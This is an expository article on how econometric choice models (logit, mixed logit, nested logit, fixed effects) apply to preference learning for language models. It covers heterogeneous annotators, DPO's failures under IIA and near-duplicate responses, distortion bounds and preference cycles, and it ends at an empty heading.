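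Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the impossibility result to any continuous choice model and show how pooling people with different preferences affects DPO. Suppose half of users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best on average. DPO also raises the second response the most if the third makes up 2 percent of the responses annotators see, but it raises the first the most if the third makes up 4 percent. Shirali and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could reorder the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions and change the top answer for 9 percent.

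### How much more the developer has to know

Knowing which judgements come from the same annotator already adds information. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by one person to estimate how much people disagree about a comparison, and then correct DPO's predicted probability for that variance:

share choosing the first response ≈ σ(h) + ½ · σ″(h) · V

Here h is the average utility gap and V is its variance across people. In their simulations, the correction moves DPO towards the policy that maximises average reward. But when applied only to the comparison where one option has 53 percent support, it raises that option's estimated utility from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true −0.2, because the variance doesn't show which side feels more strongly.

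If one representative of every type judges every pair, keeping only the pairs on which they all agree recovers the average utility gap exactly. Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = exp(u), the odds that a unanimous panel favours the first response equal the exponential of the sum of the representatives' utility gaps. If seven of ten representatives gain 1 from the first response and three lose 3, the sum is −2, and dividing by ten gives the correct average of −0.2. But such a panel is unanimous only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this direct kind must discard the comparisons on which people disagree.

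They tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. They repeated each comparison until the three users agreed, and the gain isn't adjusted for the extra judgements they collected and discarded. A developer who can collect many choices from each person could instead estimate each type's reward separately and average the estimates.

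Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. Under that model, choices and response times together identify the average weights even if tastes are not symmetric, whereas choices alone do not when the threshold is unknown.

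### The worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that choices follow a logit model that multiplies utility differences by k. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

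If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

which is 2.5 for k = 5 and about k/2 for large k. The proof hides the best response behind evenly split votes. With k = 5, suppose one person in a hundred values response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and every other response at 0.004. The enthusiasm of the few and the mild distaste of the many then cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50/50. A's average utility is 0.010 and the others' is 0.0039, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest.

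A pooled reward model does worse than this bound. Without a KL limit, its distortion for large k is at least about k and at most about k²/4. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. Suppose k = 10 and a popular response C appears in almost every comparison. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, so the pooled model scores B above A. If the reference policy hardly ever produces C, the KL limit leaves only A and B as options for the new policy, which then produces B. The average utility is 0.0002 instead of the 0.1 that A would give.

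Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, meets the lower bound exactly. It drops the single score and looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the KL limit. Because the same limit applies to those other policies, C can't distort the choice between A and B.

The exponential loss requires annotators to see very different responses from those the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the pooled model can be when annotators see responses like the reference policy's, which is closer to what many developers do. The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities wouldn't change any choices, but it would lower the ratio in the k = 5 example from 2.5 to about 1.006. The bounds are therefore better evidence about which methods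 are fragile than about how much utility a real system loses.

### Average utility, majority or something else

Researchers disagree about whether average utility is the right goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the logit as a social-choice assumption when annotators differ, and notes that DPO makes this assumption without a theory of whose preferences count. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a developer should aim for average utility, a separate utility for each group or person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

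In the earlier example, an option helps 70 percent of people a little and hurts 30 percent a lot. A policy that maximises average utility never chooses it, while one that follows the majority always does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) favours policies that represent groups in proportion to their size, which would choose it about 70 percent of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) minimises the largest regret of any type of annotator. If the policy chooses the option with probability p, the gainers' regret is 1 − p and the losers' is 3p, so the larger regret is smallest at p = 25 percent.

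The classic argument for average utility is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if everyone counts the same. Shirali and colleagues add an argument specific to comparisons. Choices can't identify the zero point of a person's utility, so adding 10 to all of one person's rewards shouldn't change the ranking of responses. Sums pass this test, but a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person fails because the addition can change who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues see no good general reason to weight people unequally. They accept that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged groups, and call the decision "inherently a social and policy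 question".

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that underweighting extreme preferences can be a safeguard, since catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. The Borda count still gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

Averaging utility across people also requires a common unit, which choices don't provide because they show each person's utility only relative to the spread of that person's own errors. Suppose the 30 percent who lose 3 are more careful judges, with errors a third as widely spread as everyone else's. On the majority's scale their loss is then 1, average utility is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the option chosen 53 percent of the time is better on average. Even unlimited choices from each person couldn't distinguish this case from one where everyone's errors are equally spread and the loss really is 3.

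## Recovering the distribution of tastes from repeated choices

When people's tastes differ, economists can estimate how those tastes are distributed across the population instead of fitting one utility function to everyone. A developer who knew this distribution could calculate average utility, train separate policies for different groups, or check how a policy treats a minority. Whether the data are enough to determine the distribution depends largely on how many choices each person makes and how many options each choice offers.

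### The mixed logit

In a mixed logit, each person chooses according to an ordinary logit, but the weights θ vary between people and follow a distribution G. The probability of choosing option i is the logit probability averaged over G:

P(i) = average over θ of exp(θ · x_i) / Σ exp(θ · x_j)

Here x_i denotes the features of option i, and the sum covers all options. G can be continuous, such as a normal distribution, or consist of a few groups, which gives what economists call a latent class model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace the general model to two studies from 1980. When a person makes several choices, they multiply the logit probabilities of those choices together before averaging over G.

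The average rarely has a formula, so researchers simulate it. Suppose annotators' weights on correctness are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and four random draws give 3.1, 0.4, 1.7 and −0.8. Annotators with these weights prefer a correct response to a wrong one with probabilities of 0.96, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.31, which average 0.68. The probability that one annotator prefers the correct response twice is the average of the squares, 0.52. The probability that two different annotators both prefer it is lower, at 0.68², or 0.46, because someone who chose correctness once probably cares about it. The gap grows with the spread of tastes. In practice, researchers use many more draws and adjust the mean and the spread until the simulated probabilities best fit the observed choices.

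Khorasani and colleagues mention a similar method for language models, MixDPO, which averages choice probabilities over a learned distribution of people's sensitivity to reward. This is a mixed logit in which only the scale varies. If every sensitivity is positive, everyone in the model ranks the responses in the same order, so it can't represent people who disagree about which response is better.

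### What the approximation theorem leaves open

McFadden and Train prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as we like. Their proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the recorded variables whose weights are random, and then adds Gumbel errors small enough to have almost no effect on the choices.

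The theorem allows the researcher to add features such as squares and products, but a mixed logit with a fixed list of features may be far less flexible. Suppose people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths coded −1, 0 and 1, and utility is a weight a times length. The medium answer's share among people with weight a is 1/(exp(a) + 1 + exp(−a)), which is never more than one third. If 60 percent of people choose the medium answer, no distribution of a can fit that share. Adding squared length as a feature removes the one-third limit.

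A good fit also doesn't show that G is the true distribution of tastes. In McFadden and Train's construction, the random weights reflect unrecorded attributes of the options as well as unrecorded traits of the people. Identical people with normally distributed errors could therefore appear to have different tastes. McFadden and Train add that their theorem gives no practical guidance on choosing G or the number of terms in the utility, and that several distributions might fit equally well. However, they cite simulations in which a few groups or a few random factors captured quite complex patterns.

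### Opposite conclusions from the same choices

Researchers often pick a convenient distribution, and the choice can determine the result. Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found that estimates were very sensitive to the assumed distribution of unrecorded differences between people. Their models concern durations, such as how long people stay unemployed, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to discrete choice. They developed an estimator that doesn't assume a particular distribution. For a sample of unemployed workers, its results agreed with standard job search theory, while those of conventional estimators did not.

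The same thing can happen with comparisons. In the earlier example, an option gives 70 percent of people a gain of 1 and the other 30 percent a loss of 3, so average utility is −0.2. Suppose each person judges the option against the alternative twice, with independent errors. The option wins 52.6 percent of judgements, and 37.5 percent of people choose it both times. A normal distribution of utilities with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 2 gives the same two figures. A researcher who assumes normal tastes would conclude that, on average, the option helps people, while one who assumes two groups could conclude that it harms them.

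Researchers can distinguish a two-group population from one with normally distributed tastes by collecting more judgements from each person. With five judgements each, 14.6 percent of people in the two-group population choose the option every time, compared with 21.5 percent if tastes are normally distributed. A sample of 1,000 people would easily show the difference, as long as they don't remember and repeat their earlier answers.

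### What one choice per person reveals

Most preference data sets treat each judgement as if it came from a different person. Suppose utility is proportional to a single feature, two responses differ by z in that feature, and people's weights on it are b. For small z, the share choosing the first response is

½ + (z/4) · average of b − (z³/48) · average of b³ + …

The even powers are missing because the logistic curve is symmetric. The slope of the share at z = 0 therefore gives the average taste, but we can't recover the average of b² from binary choices, so we can't tell how much people disagree.

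In the simplest example, from Chidambaram and colleagues, half of all people have weights θ and the other half have −θ, so every pair of responses splits 50/50, whatever θ is. The data would be the same if everyone were indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the related question of whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or arises because annotators had to pick a winner when they had no clear preference.

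A second choice by the same person distinguishes opposing tastes from indifference. If each person's weight on an attribute is either 2 or −2, and the responses differ by 1 on that attribute, a person makes the same choice twice 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if everyone is indifferent.

A single choice among three responses can also distinguish two camps from indifferent people. With feature values of −1, 0 and 1, the two camps together choose each outer response 44 percent of the time and the middle one 12 percent of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time. Two-way comparisons can then show whether there are two camps or everybody dislikes the middle response. If everybody disliked it, it would lose 79 percent of comparisons with either outer response, but with two camps it loses only half.

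Fox, Kim and colleagues prove the general result in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012), and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to annotators. With three or more options, one choice per person and unlimited people, only one distribution of weights fits the choice probabilities. The features need to vary only within a small region that includes zero, whereas related work required a feature with a very wide range. The distribution's tails must be light enough for its moments to determine it, and people's tastes must be independent of the options they see. The proof also assumes that utility is linear in the features and that the errors are Gumbel.

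Linearity is a strong assumption. Under it, even anonymous binary comparisons could reveal the harm in the example of the narrow majority. If people judged a version with only a tenth of the feature, gains would be 0.1 and losses 0.3, and 49.5 percent would choose it. Strong and weak preferences would then count in proportion to their size, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. But detecting so small a departure from an even split with 80 percent probability would take about 83,000 judgements. Without linearity, a tenth of the feature need not cause a tenth of the harm, and Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average reward in this general case.

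### Removing a personal constant

Researchers don't always need to know the distribution of tastes. If commuters differ in how much they enjoy driving, v, a researcher who wants the value of a minute can remove v instead of modelling it. Econometricians call this method the conditional logit, though McFadden used the same name for the ordinary logit with several options. Honoré and Kyriazidou, in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, credit the method to Rasch and Andersen.

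Suppose a commuter makes two trips with indexes t₁ and t₂, and drives on each with probability σ(t + v). Dividing the probability of driving only on the second trip by the probability of driving only on the first gives

[σ(t₂ + v) · σ(−t₁ − v)] / [σ(t₁ + v) · σ(−t₂ − v)] = exp(t₂ − t₁)

because σ(u)/σ(−u) = exp(u), and v cancels. Among commuters who drive exactly once, the share who do so on the second trip is therefore σ(t₂ − t₁), however v is distributed and however it is related to the features. If a minute is worth 0.03 and driving saves 10 minutes on the first trip and 40 on the second, this share is σ(0.9), or 71 percent, both for people who love driving and for those who hate it.

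People who always drive or never drive drop out of the calculation, which wastes data. The share of commuters who drive exactly once, and so remain, is 46 percent when v = 0 but only 12 percent when v = 2. The method also gives no information about v, so the average partial effect remains unknown.

An annotator's general leniency is a constant of this kind. Suppose an annotator judges responses one at a time and approves y with probability σ(r(y) + v), where v is the annotator's leniency. If the annotator approves exactly one of two responses, the chance that it is y rather than y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Pairing each annotator's approvals with the same annotator's rejections therefore removes leniency from the data. But it can't remove differences in annotators' weights, because a person's weight on correctness, for example, matters more in some comparisons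 than in others.

The cancellation also depends on the logistic curve. Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, studies two choices per person when v can be related to the features in any way and the error distribution is known. If the features are bounded and the index can shift by a constant α between the two choices, the data can determine the coefficients in general only if the errors are logistic. Removing v requires a fixed combination of the outcome probabilities that equals zero for every v. For this to hold when v is very large or very negative, the combination must leave out the probabilities of driving twice and never driving. The remaining terms cancel only if the odds F/(1 − F) at v + α are a constant multiple of the odds at v. Only exponential odds satisfy this, which makes F logistic.

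If the features are unbounded, Manski's 1987 estimator, which applies maximum score to people whose choices change, still finds the coefficients up to scale. But Chamberlain proves that no estimator can reach the usual n^(−1/2) rate unless the errors are logistic. A wrong link therefore matters more here than in a pooled model, where it often did little harm.

Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020), in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, show that the result is less strict when people make three or more choices. The odds can then be a sum of several exponentials with known growth rates and unknown weights, and estimation at the usual rate is possible. This doesn't help with comparisons whose errors are symmetric, because symmetry requires the odds at s and −s to multiply to one. A sum of two or more exponentials with positive weights can't satisfy this at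 every s, so the logistic is the only symmetric member of the family.

All these methods assume that one choice doesn't influence the next. An annotator who picks the longer response five times in a row may like long answers or may have fallen into a habit. Honoré and Kyriazidou show how to separate a personal constant from the effect of that person's previous choice, which takes at least four observations per person. Their estimator compares people whose features stay the same between two periods, and with continuous features it converges more slowly than an ordinary logit.

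### Learning types of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, combines a latent class model with DPO. It assumes that annotators belong to a small number of unknown types, and trains one policy for each:

1. Start with a copy of the reference model for each type, and assume that all types are equally common.
2. For each annotator and type, multiply the type's share by the probability that its policy gives to each of the annotator's choices. Rescale the results to add up to one across types.
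3. Set each type's share to its average weight across annotators, and train its policy with DPO, counting each annotator's choices in proportion to that annotator's weight.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two types are equally common, and each of an annotator's choices has probability 0.8 under the first type's policy and 0.4 under the second's. The annotator's weight on the first type is 0.67 after one choice and 0.89 after three. For choices among three responses, the algorithm uses the three-option logit instead of the two-option one.

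To test whether the third response helps, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities choosing between descriptive phrases. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first, and each user made one choice. For each personality, they report the accuracy of the trained policy that suited it best:

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
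| DPO with known types and plentiful data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Clusters based on text, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Clusters based on text, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped EM-DPO with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but not with the third personality, for which ordinary DPO was the most accurate of the methods that weren't given the types in advance. The differences are small. A single policy can't average more than 50 percent accuracy for two exactly opposite personalities judging the same pairs, yet ordinary DPO averaged 52.2 percent, so chance probably moves these figures by a couple of points. A choice among three options also provides more information than a choice between two,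 even when both would identify the tastes. All the methods that weren't given the types were far less accurate than DPO with known types.

In a second experiment, each simulated user answered 32 questions with probabilities taken from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for the other two. Combining EM-DPO's policies to limit the worst regret worked better, and reduced the largest regret of any group to 1.73, from 3.18 with ordinary DPO. Neither experiment used real people's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues also warn that EM-DPO is sensitive to its starting point and that real tastes probably vary continuously instead of falling into types.

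### When users write their own prompts

The identification result requires tastes to be independent of the options people see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this assumption fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive technical answers and tend to like them. A reward model may then predict that everyone who asks a medical question prefers technical answers, because its training data include few laypeople's judgments of such answers.

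They simulated the problem with a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in which every pair has synthetic labels for both criteria. They varied how often the annotator's criterion matched the type of prompt, from half the time, as in random assignment, to always. The reward models received each annotator's criterion as an input. When the criterion always matched, all three models were accurate on new matched pairs but scored just under 55 percent on mismatched pairs, such as harmlessness judgements of ordinary requests for help. Mixing the prompts more evenly across the two criteria improved all three.

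The model's design also affected performance. A network with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each criterion did better than one that took the criterion as an extra input. Performance improved further when a second network was trained to predict the criterion from the shared representation, and the first was penalized for representations that made this easy. But when criteria and prompts did not overlap, no design could make up for the missing data. Real data sets also seldom record an annotator's criterion.

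Correlated features cause a similar problem even when everyone has the same tastes. In another experiment, rewards weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model was right on 67.8 percent of new pairs like those in training but only 59.7 percent of pairs with a negative correlation. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback, the data set used, is 0.63.

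### How many choices a personal reward model needs

Personalised reward models estimate a reward for each individual. Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary choices can identify one person's weights without any assumption about other people, if the comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features. A reward model with 8,192 features would therefore need at least 8,192 different comparisons from each annotator, and the probability of each choice, not just one answer.

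Low-rank reward models, such as LoRe, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite, reduce the number of unknowns by treating each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, so that only the mixture weights differ between people. Even these weights are hard to estimate from a few choices. If the value of a shared reward function typically differs by 1 between two responses, the standard error of a person's weight on it is at least 0.45 after 20 comparisons and 0.82 after six. Raj's formula shrinks individual estimates towards the average. If the true weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the person's own estimate contributes at most 56 percent of the result after 20 comparisons and 27 percent after six, and the average contributes the rest.

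Marketing researchers, too, often have only ten to twenty survey choices or a few dozen purchases per person, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*. The standard remedy, hierarchical Bayes, assumes that individual weights come from a population distribution and pulls each person's estimate towards the average. This can distort the estimates for unusual consumers, who are often the people a personal model is meant to serve.

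Liu and Zhang instead used a network trained on many synthetic prediction tasks and gave it a consumer's past choices as context. On yogurt purchases, it predicted new choices better than hierarchical Bayes and ran 16 times as fast. The advantage was largest for people with 10 to 40 purchases, and most of the improvement came from labeling each choice with the consumer who made it. But the network predicts choices without estimating a utility function, so a developer couldn't use it directly as a reward.

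Public preference data often don't identify the annotator. Anthropic's released helpfulness and harmlessness data contain pairs of preferred and rejected conversations without annotator identifiers, so nobody can link two judgements by the same person. PRISM includes annotator identifiers, but its 8,011 conversations come from about 1,400 people, an average of fewer than six each. Annotators usually score several responses to the opening prompt, which yields more comparisons, but only on the few topics each annotator chose. A developer collecting new data could give every annotator some randomly assigned prompts with three responses each, which would provide repeated choices and make the prompts independent of the annotators' tastes.

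## Errors that are correlated when there are more than two options

The logit also assumes that errors are independent across options. With two options, the errors affect the choice only through their difference, so a correlation between them changes only how noisy the comparison is. With three or more options, correlation affects the share of choices each option gets.

### The red bus and the blue bus

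In the original example, 57 percent of commuters drive and the rest take the bus, which is blue. Suppose the company adds a red bus with the same route, time and fare. Nobody has a reason to stop driving, but the logit predicts that the share of drivers will fall to

exp(−2.5) / (exp(−2.5) + 2 · exp(−2.8)) = 40 percent

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses a version of this standard example. Under the logit, the ratio of two choice probabilities is

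P(i) / P(j) = exp(V(i) − V(j))

The ratio doesn't depend on any other option, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The odds of driving rather than taking the blue bus must therefore stay at 1.35 to 1 when the red bus is added, so the red bus must draw the same fraction of drivers as of blue bus riders.

The logit makes this mistake because it gives the red bus its own independent error. The better of two equally good buses is then worth log 2 = 0.69 more than one bus, as if the bus trip had become 12 minutes shorter. In reality, the errors are correlated, since a commuter with a heavy bag dislikes both buses equally. Changing the shape of the error distribution doesn't help, because three equally good options each get a third of the choices whenever their errors are independent and come from the same distribution.

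Differences in taste also make aggregate choice shares violate IIA, even when each person's own choices satisfy it. Suppose each commuter follows a logit, and the car's utility is 2 higher than the bus's for half of them and 2 lower for the other half. With one bus, 50 percent drive. With two, 79 percent of the first group drive and 6 percent of the second, or 43 percent overall. A pooled logit fitted to the one-bus shares predicts 33 percent.

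### Testing for IIA

IIA is convenient when it holds, because a researcher can then estimate the weights from choices among only some of the options. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper published in 1984, turn this into a test. They fit the logit to all the options, drop one or more options along with the people who chose them, and fit it again. If IIA holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. With c for the first set and a for the second, the test statistic is

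T = (a − c)′ [Var(a) − Var(c)]⁻¹ (a − c)

which has a chi-square distribution in large samples.

They applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the estimated weight on operating cost almost tripled, and the implied discount rate fell from about 120 percent a year to 40 percent. The test statistic T was 20.9 with 6 degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, a value at least that large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand samples. The rejection could also mean that the utility function left out or mismeasured something important.

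The Hausman-McFadden test became popular but works poorly. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, counted 276 published studies that had used it. Of the reported values, 16 percent were negative, which is impossible for a chi-square variable. In simulations, the chi-square distribution was a poor approximation even with 100,000 observations. The usual formula for Var(a) treats the people who chose one of the remaining options as a fixed group, although who is in that group depends on the errors. Vijverberg instead weights everybody by their predicted probability of choosing one of those options. This makes the chi-square approximation accurate in small samples, though the corrected test sometimes has little power. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, concluded from simulations that tests that drop options are unsatisfactory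 for applied work.

### Letting errors be correlated

The nested logit puts similar options into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated errors. The utility of the bus nest is

λ · log( exp(V(red)/λ) + exp(V(blue)/λ) )

and the commuter chooses between this and the car as in an ordinary logit. When the buses are equally good, a second one adds λ log 2. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit, and 40 percent drive. The share rises to 49 percent at λ = 0.5 and returns to 57 percent as λ approaches zero. Researchers can test whether λ equals 1, and on the dryer data Hausman and McFadden rejected the logit this way too. IIA still holds within each nest, however, and the researcher has to decide in advance which options belong together.

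The multinomial probit doesn't need nests, because it gives the errors a joint normal distribution with any pattern of correlation. If the car and two buses are equally good and the buses' errors have a correlation of 0.8, 43 percent of commuters drive. The amount of computation needed for the choice probabilities limited the model's use for a long time.

Jeremy Fox's 2007 estimator extends maximum score estimation to more than two options. Yan and Yoo (2017), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, explain that one choice among J options yields J − 1 pairwise results, since the chosen option beat each of the others. Fox's estimator picks the weights that correctly predict as many of these results as possible. It requires that options with higher systematic utility be chosen more often, which holds if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that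 swapping the options' labels leaves the errors' joint distribution unchanged.

Two buses that resemble each other more than they resemble a car violate this condition. Suppose each bus is better than the car by 0.1 and the buses share an error. Then 47.5 percent of commuters drive and about 26 percent take each bus, so comparing these shares in pairs wrongly favours the car over each bus.

Yan and Yoo solve this by using data in which people rank all the options. A ranking shows which of any two options a person prefers, whether or not either came first. Their version of maximum score then requires only that the difference between any two options' errors have a median of zero, so it is consistent even when the true model is a nested logit or a multinomial probit.

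### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write several versions of the same answer, which are analogous to the red and blue buses. In ordinary pairwise training, their correlated errors have the same effect as noise that varies across pairs. If the errors of two responses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.75, the difference between the errors has half the standard deviation it would have if they were independent. The logit therefore inflates the reward gap between similar responses by a factor of two, relative to how it scales the gap between unrelated ones.

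*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that correlated errors do much more damage when annotators choose among more than two responses. Suppose 60 percent of annotators want an informative answer and 40 percent want a concise one. Each annotator sees two informative answers and one concise answer, and those who want an informative answer pick between the two at random. Each informative answer then wins 30 percent of the time and the concise one wins 40 percent. A logit fitted to these choices gives the concise answer a reward that is higher by log(40/30) = 0.29. If annotators had instead compared one informative answer with one concise answer, the informative answer's reward would have been higher by log(60/40) = 0.41. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the concise answer over an informative one by 18 under the three-way fit, but divides them by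 58 under the pairwise fit.

In this setting, the logit assigns the higher reward to whichever kind of answer annotators choose more often than its share of the responses shown. With one answer of each kind, that share is one half, so the majority's favourite gets the higher reward. If the reference policy writes informative answers 80 percent of the time and annotators choose among four of its responses, informative answers make up 66 percent of the responses on average when both kinds appear. They then get the lower reward if only 60 percent of annotators prefer them. Xu and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization (DPO) fails under the same condition.

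They also trained a reward model, built on a small version of PaLM 2, on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70 percent of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70 percent of test choices correctly. When it was trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, but the theory predicts this reversal.

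Some algorithms fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the policy's own log probability as the reward. If 60 percent of people prefer the first of two kinds of answer, each answer of that kind gets 1.5 times the probability of each answer of the second kind. With 10 possible answers of the first kind and 100 of the second, the policy gives the kind most people prefer a total probability of only 15/115, or about 13 percent. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for another method, SLiC, and expect both methods to favour long answers because there are more ways to phrase them. Ordinary DPO avoids this problem because it measures probabilities relative to the reference policy, in which the 100 versions already share the probability of their kind.

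### Using rankings

A developer who wants more information per prompt can ask annotators to rank several responses. The rank-ordered logit, known in machine learning as the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. The developer can instead break each ranking into pairs and fit the two-option logit, as OpenAI did in 2022 for InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time.

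For two informative answers and one concise one, with 60 percent of annotators wanting information, the fits are:

| Feedback | Loss | Reward lead of an informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Three-option logit | −0.29 |
| Best of three | Broken into pairs | −0.29 |
| Full ranking | Rank-ordered logit | 0.69 |
| Full ranking | Broken into pairs | 0.41 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that breaking multi-way choices into pairs might be more robust. In this example, it helps only if annotators rank all the responses. If they report only their top choice, and it is one of the two near-duplicate informative answers, the other gets no credit for also beating the concise one. The rank-ordered logit has the opposite bias and favors duplicated answers, putting the informative ones first whenever more than 44 percent of annotators prefer them.

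*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) also finds that full rankings have an advantage when errors are independent. Pairs taken from full rankings recover the order of the responses even when the exact error distribution is unknown. Learning the order from winners alone is harder, because some responses may hardly ever win. Choices among three responses can still help show how tastes differ, as long as the fitted model allows for those differences.

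*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicate responses can also affect pairwise training when annotators' tastes differ. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C and 70 percent prefer B to C. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rates, which are 57.5 percent for A and 55 percent for B. Adding a copy of C changes these to 56.7 and 60 percent, so B overtakes A. The paper proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a case study with simulated annotators and one prompt, adding near-duplicates changed this method's rewards much less than the standard ones.

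AI models now make many of the comparisons, and they violate IIA too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Every added option shifted the log odds between the correct answer and a rival by more than run-to-run noise. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed this effect but lowered accuracy.

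### Preference cycles

Sometimes no reward function can fit the pairwise choices. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match these shares, A would have to score log 2 higher than B, B log 2 higher than C, and C log 2 higher than A. These gaps add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, but under any reward function they must add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model scores all three responses equally, and its average loss is 0.057 above the minimum possible for these choices.

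Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the features a reward model uses. They split the excess loss into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p, p_φ) + average KL(p_φ, σ(reward gap))

Here p is the true share preferring one response to another, and p_φ is the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The first part measures the loss from differences the features miss, and the second measures the loss from preferences no single reward can fit. In the example, a feature that doesn't distinguish A from C hides the cycle. B beats C two thirds of the time and beats A one third of the time, so p_φ is one half, and the whole loss of 0.057 falls in the first part. Adding a second feature that distinguishes A from C moves the whole loss to the second part.

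Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make the fit worse. In their experiments, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The decomposition alone doesn't explain this, because a reward model doesn't have to use an added feature. With unlimited data and exact fitting, extra features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so the increase must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. Their result shows that better features can't remove the loss from a cycle. That loss is at least a constant times the square of the sum of the three gaps. A similar result holds for DPO.

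### Cycles within one person

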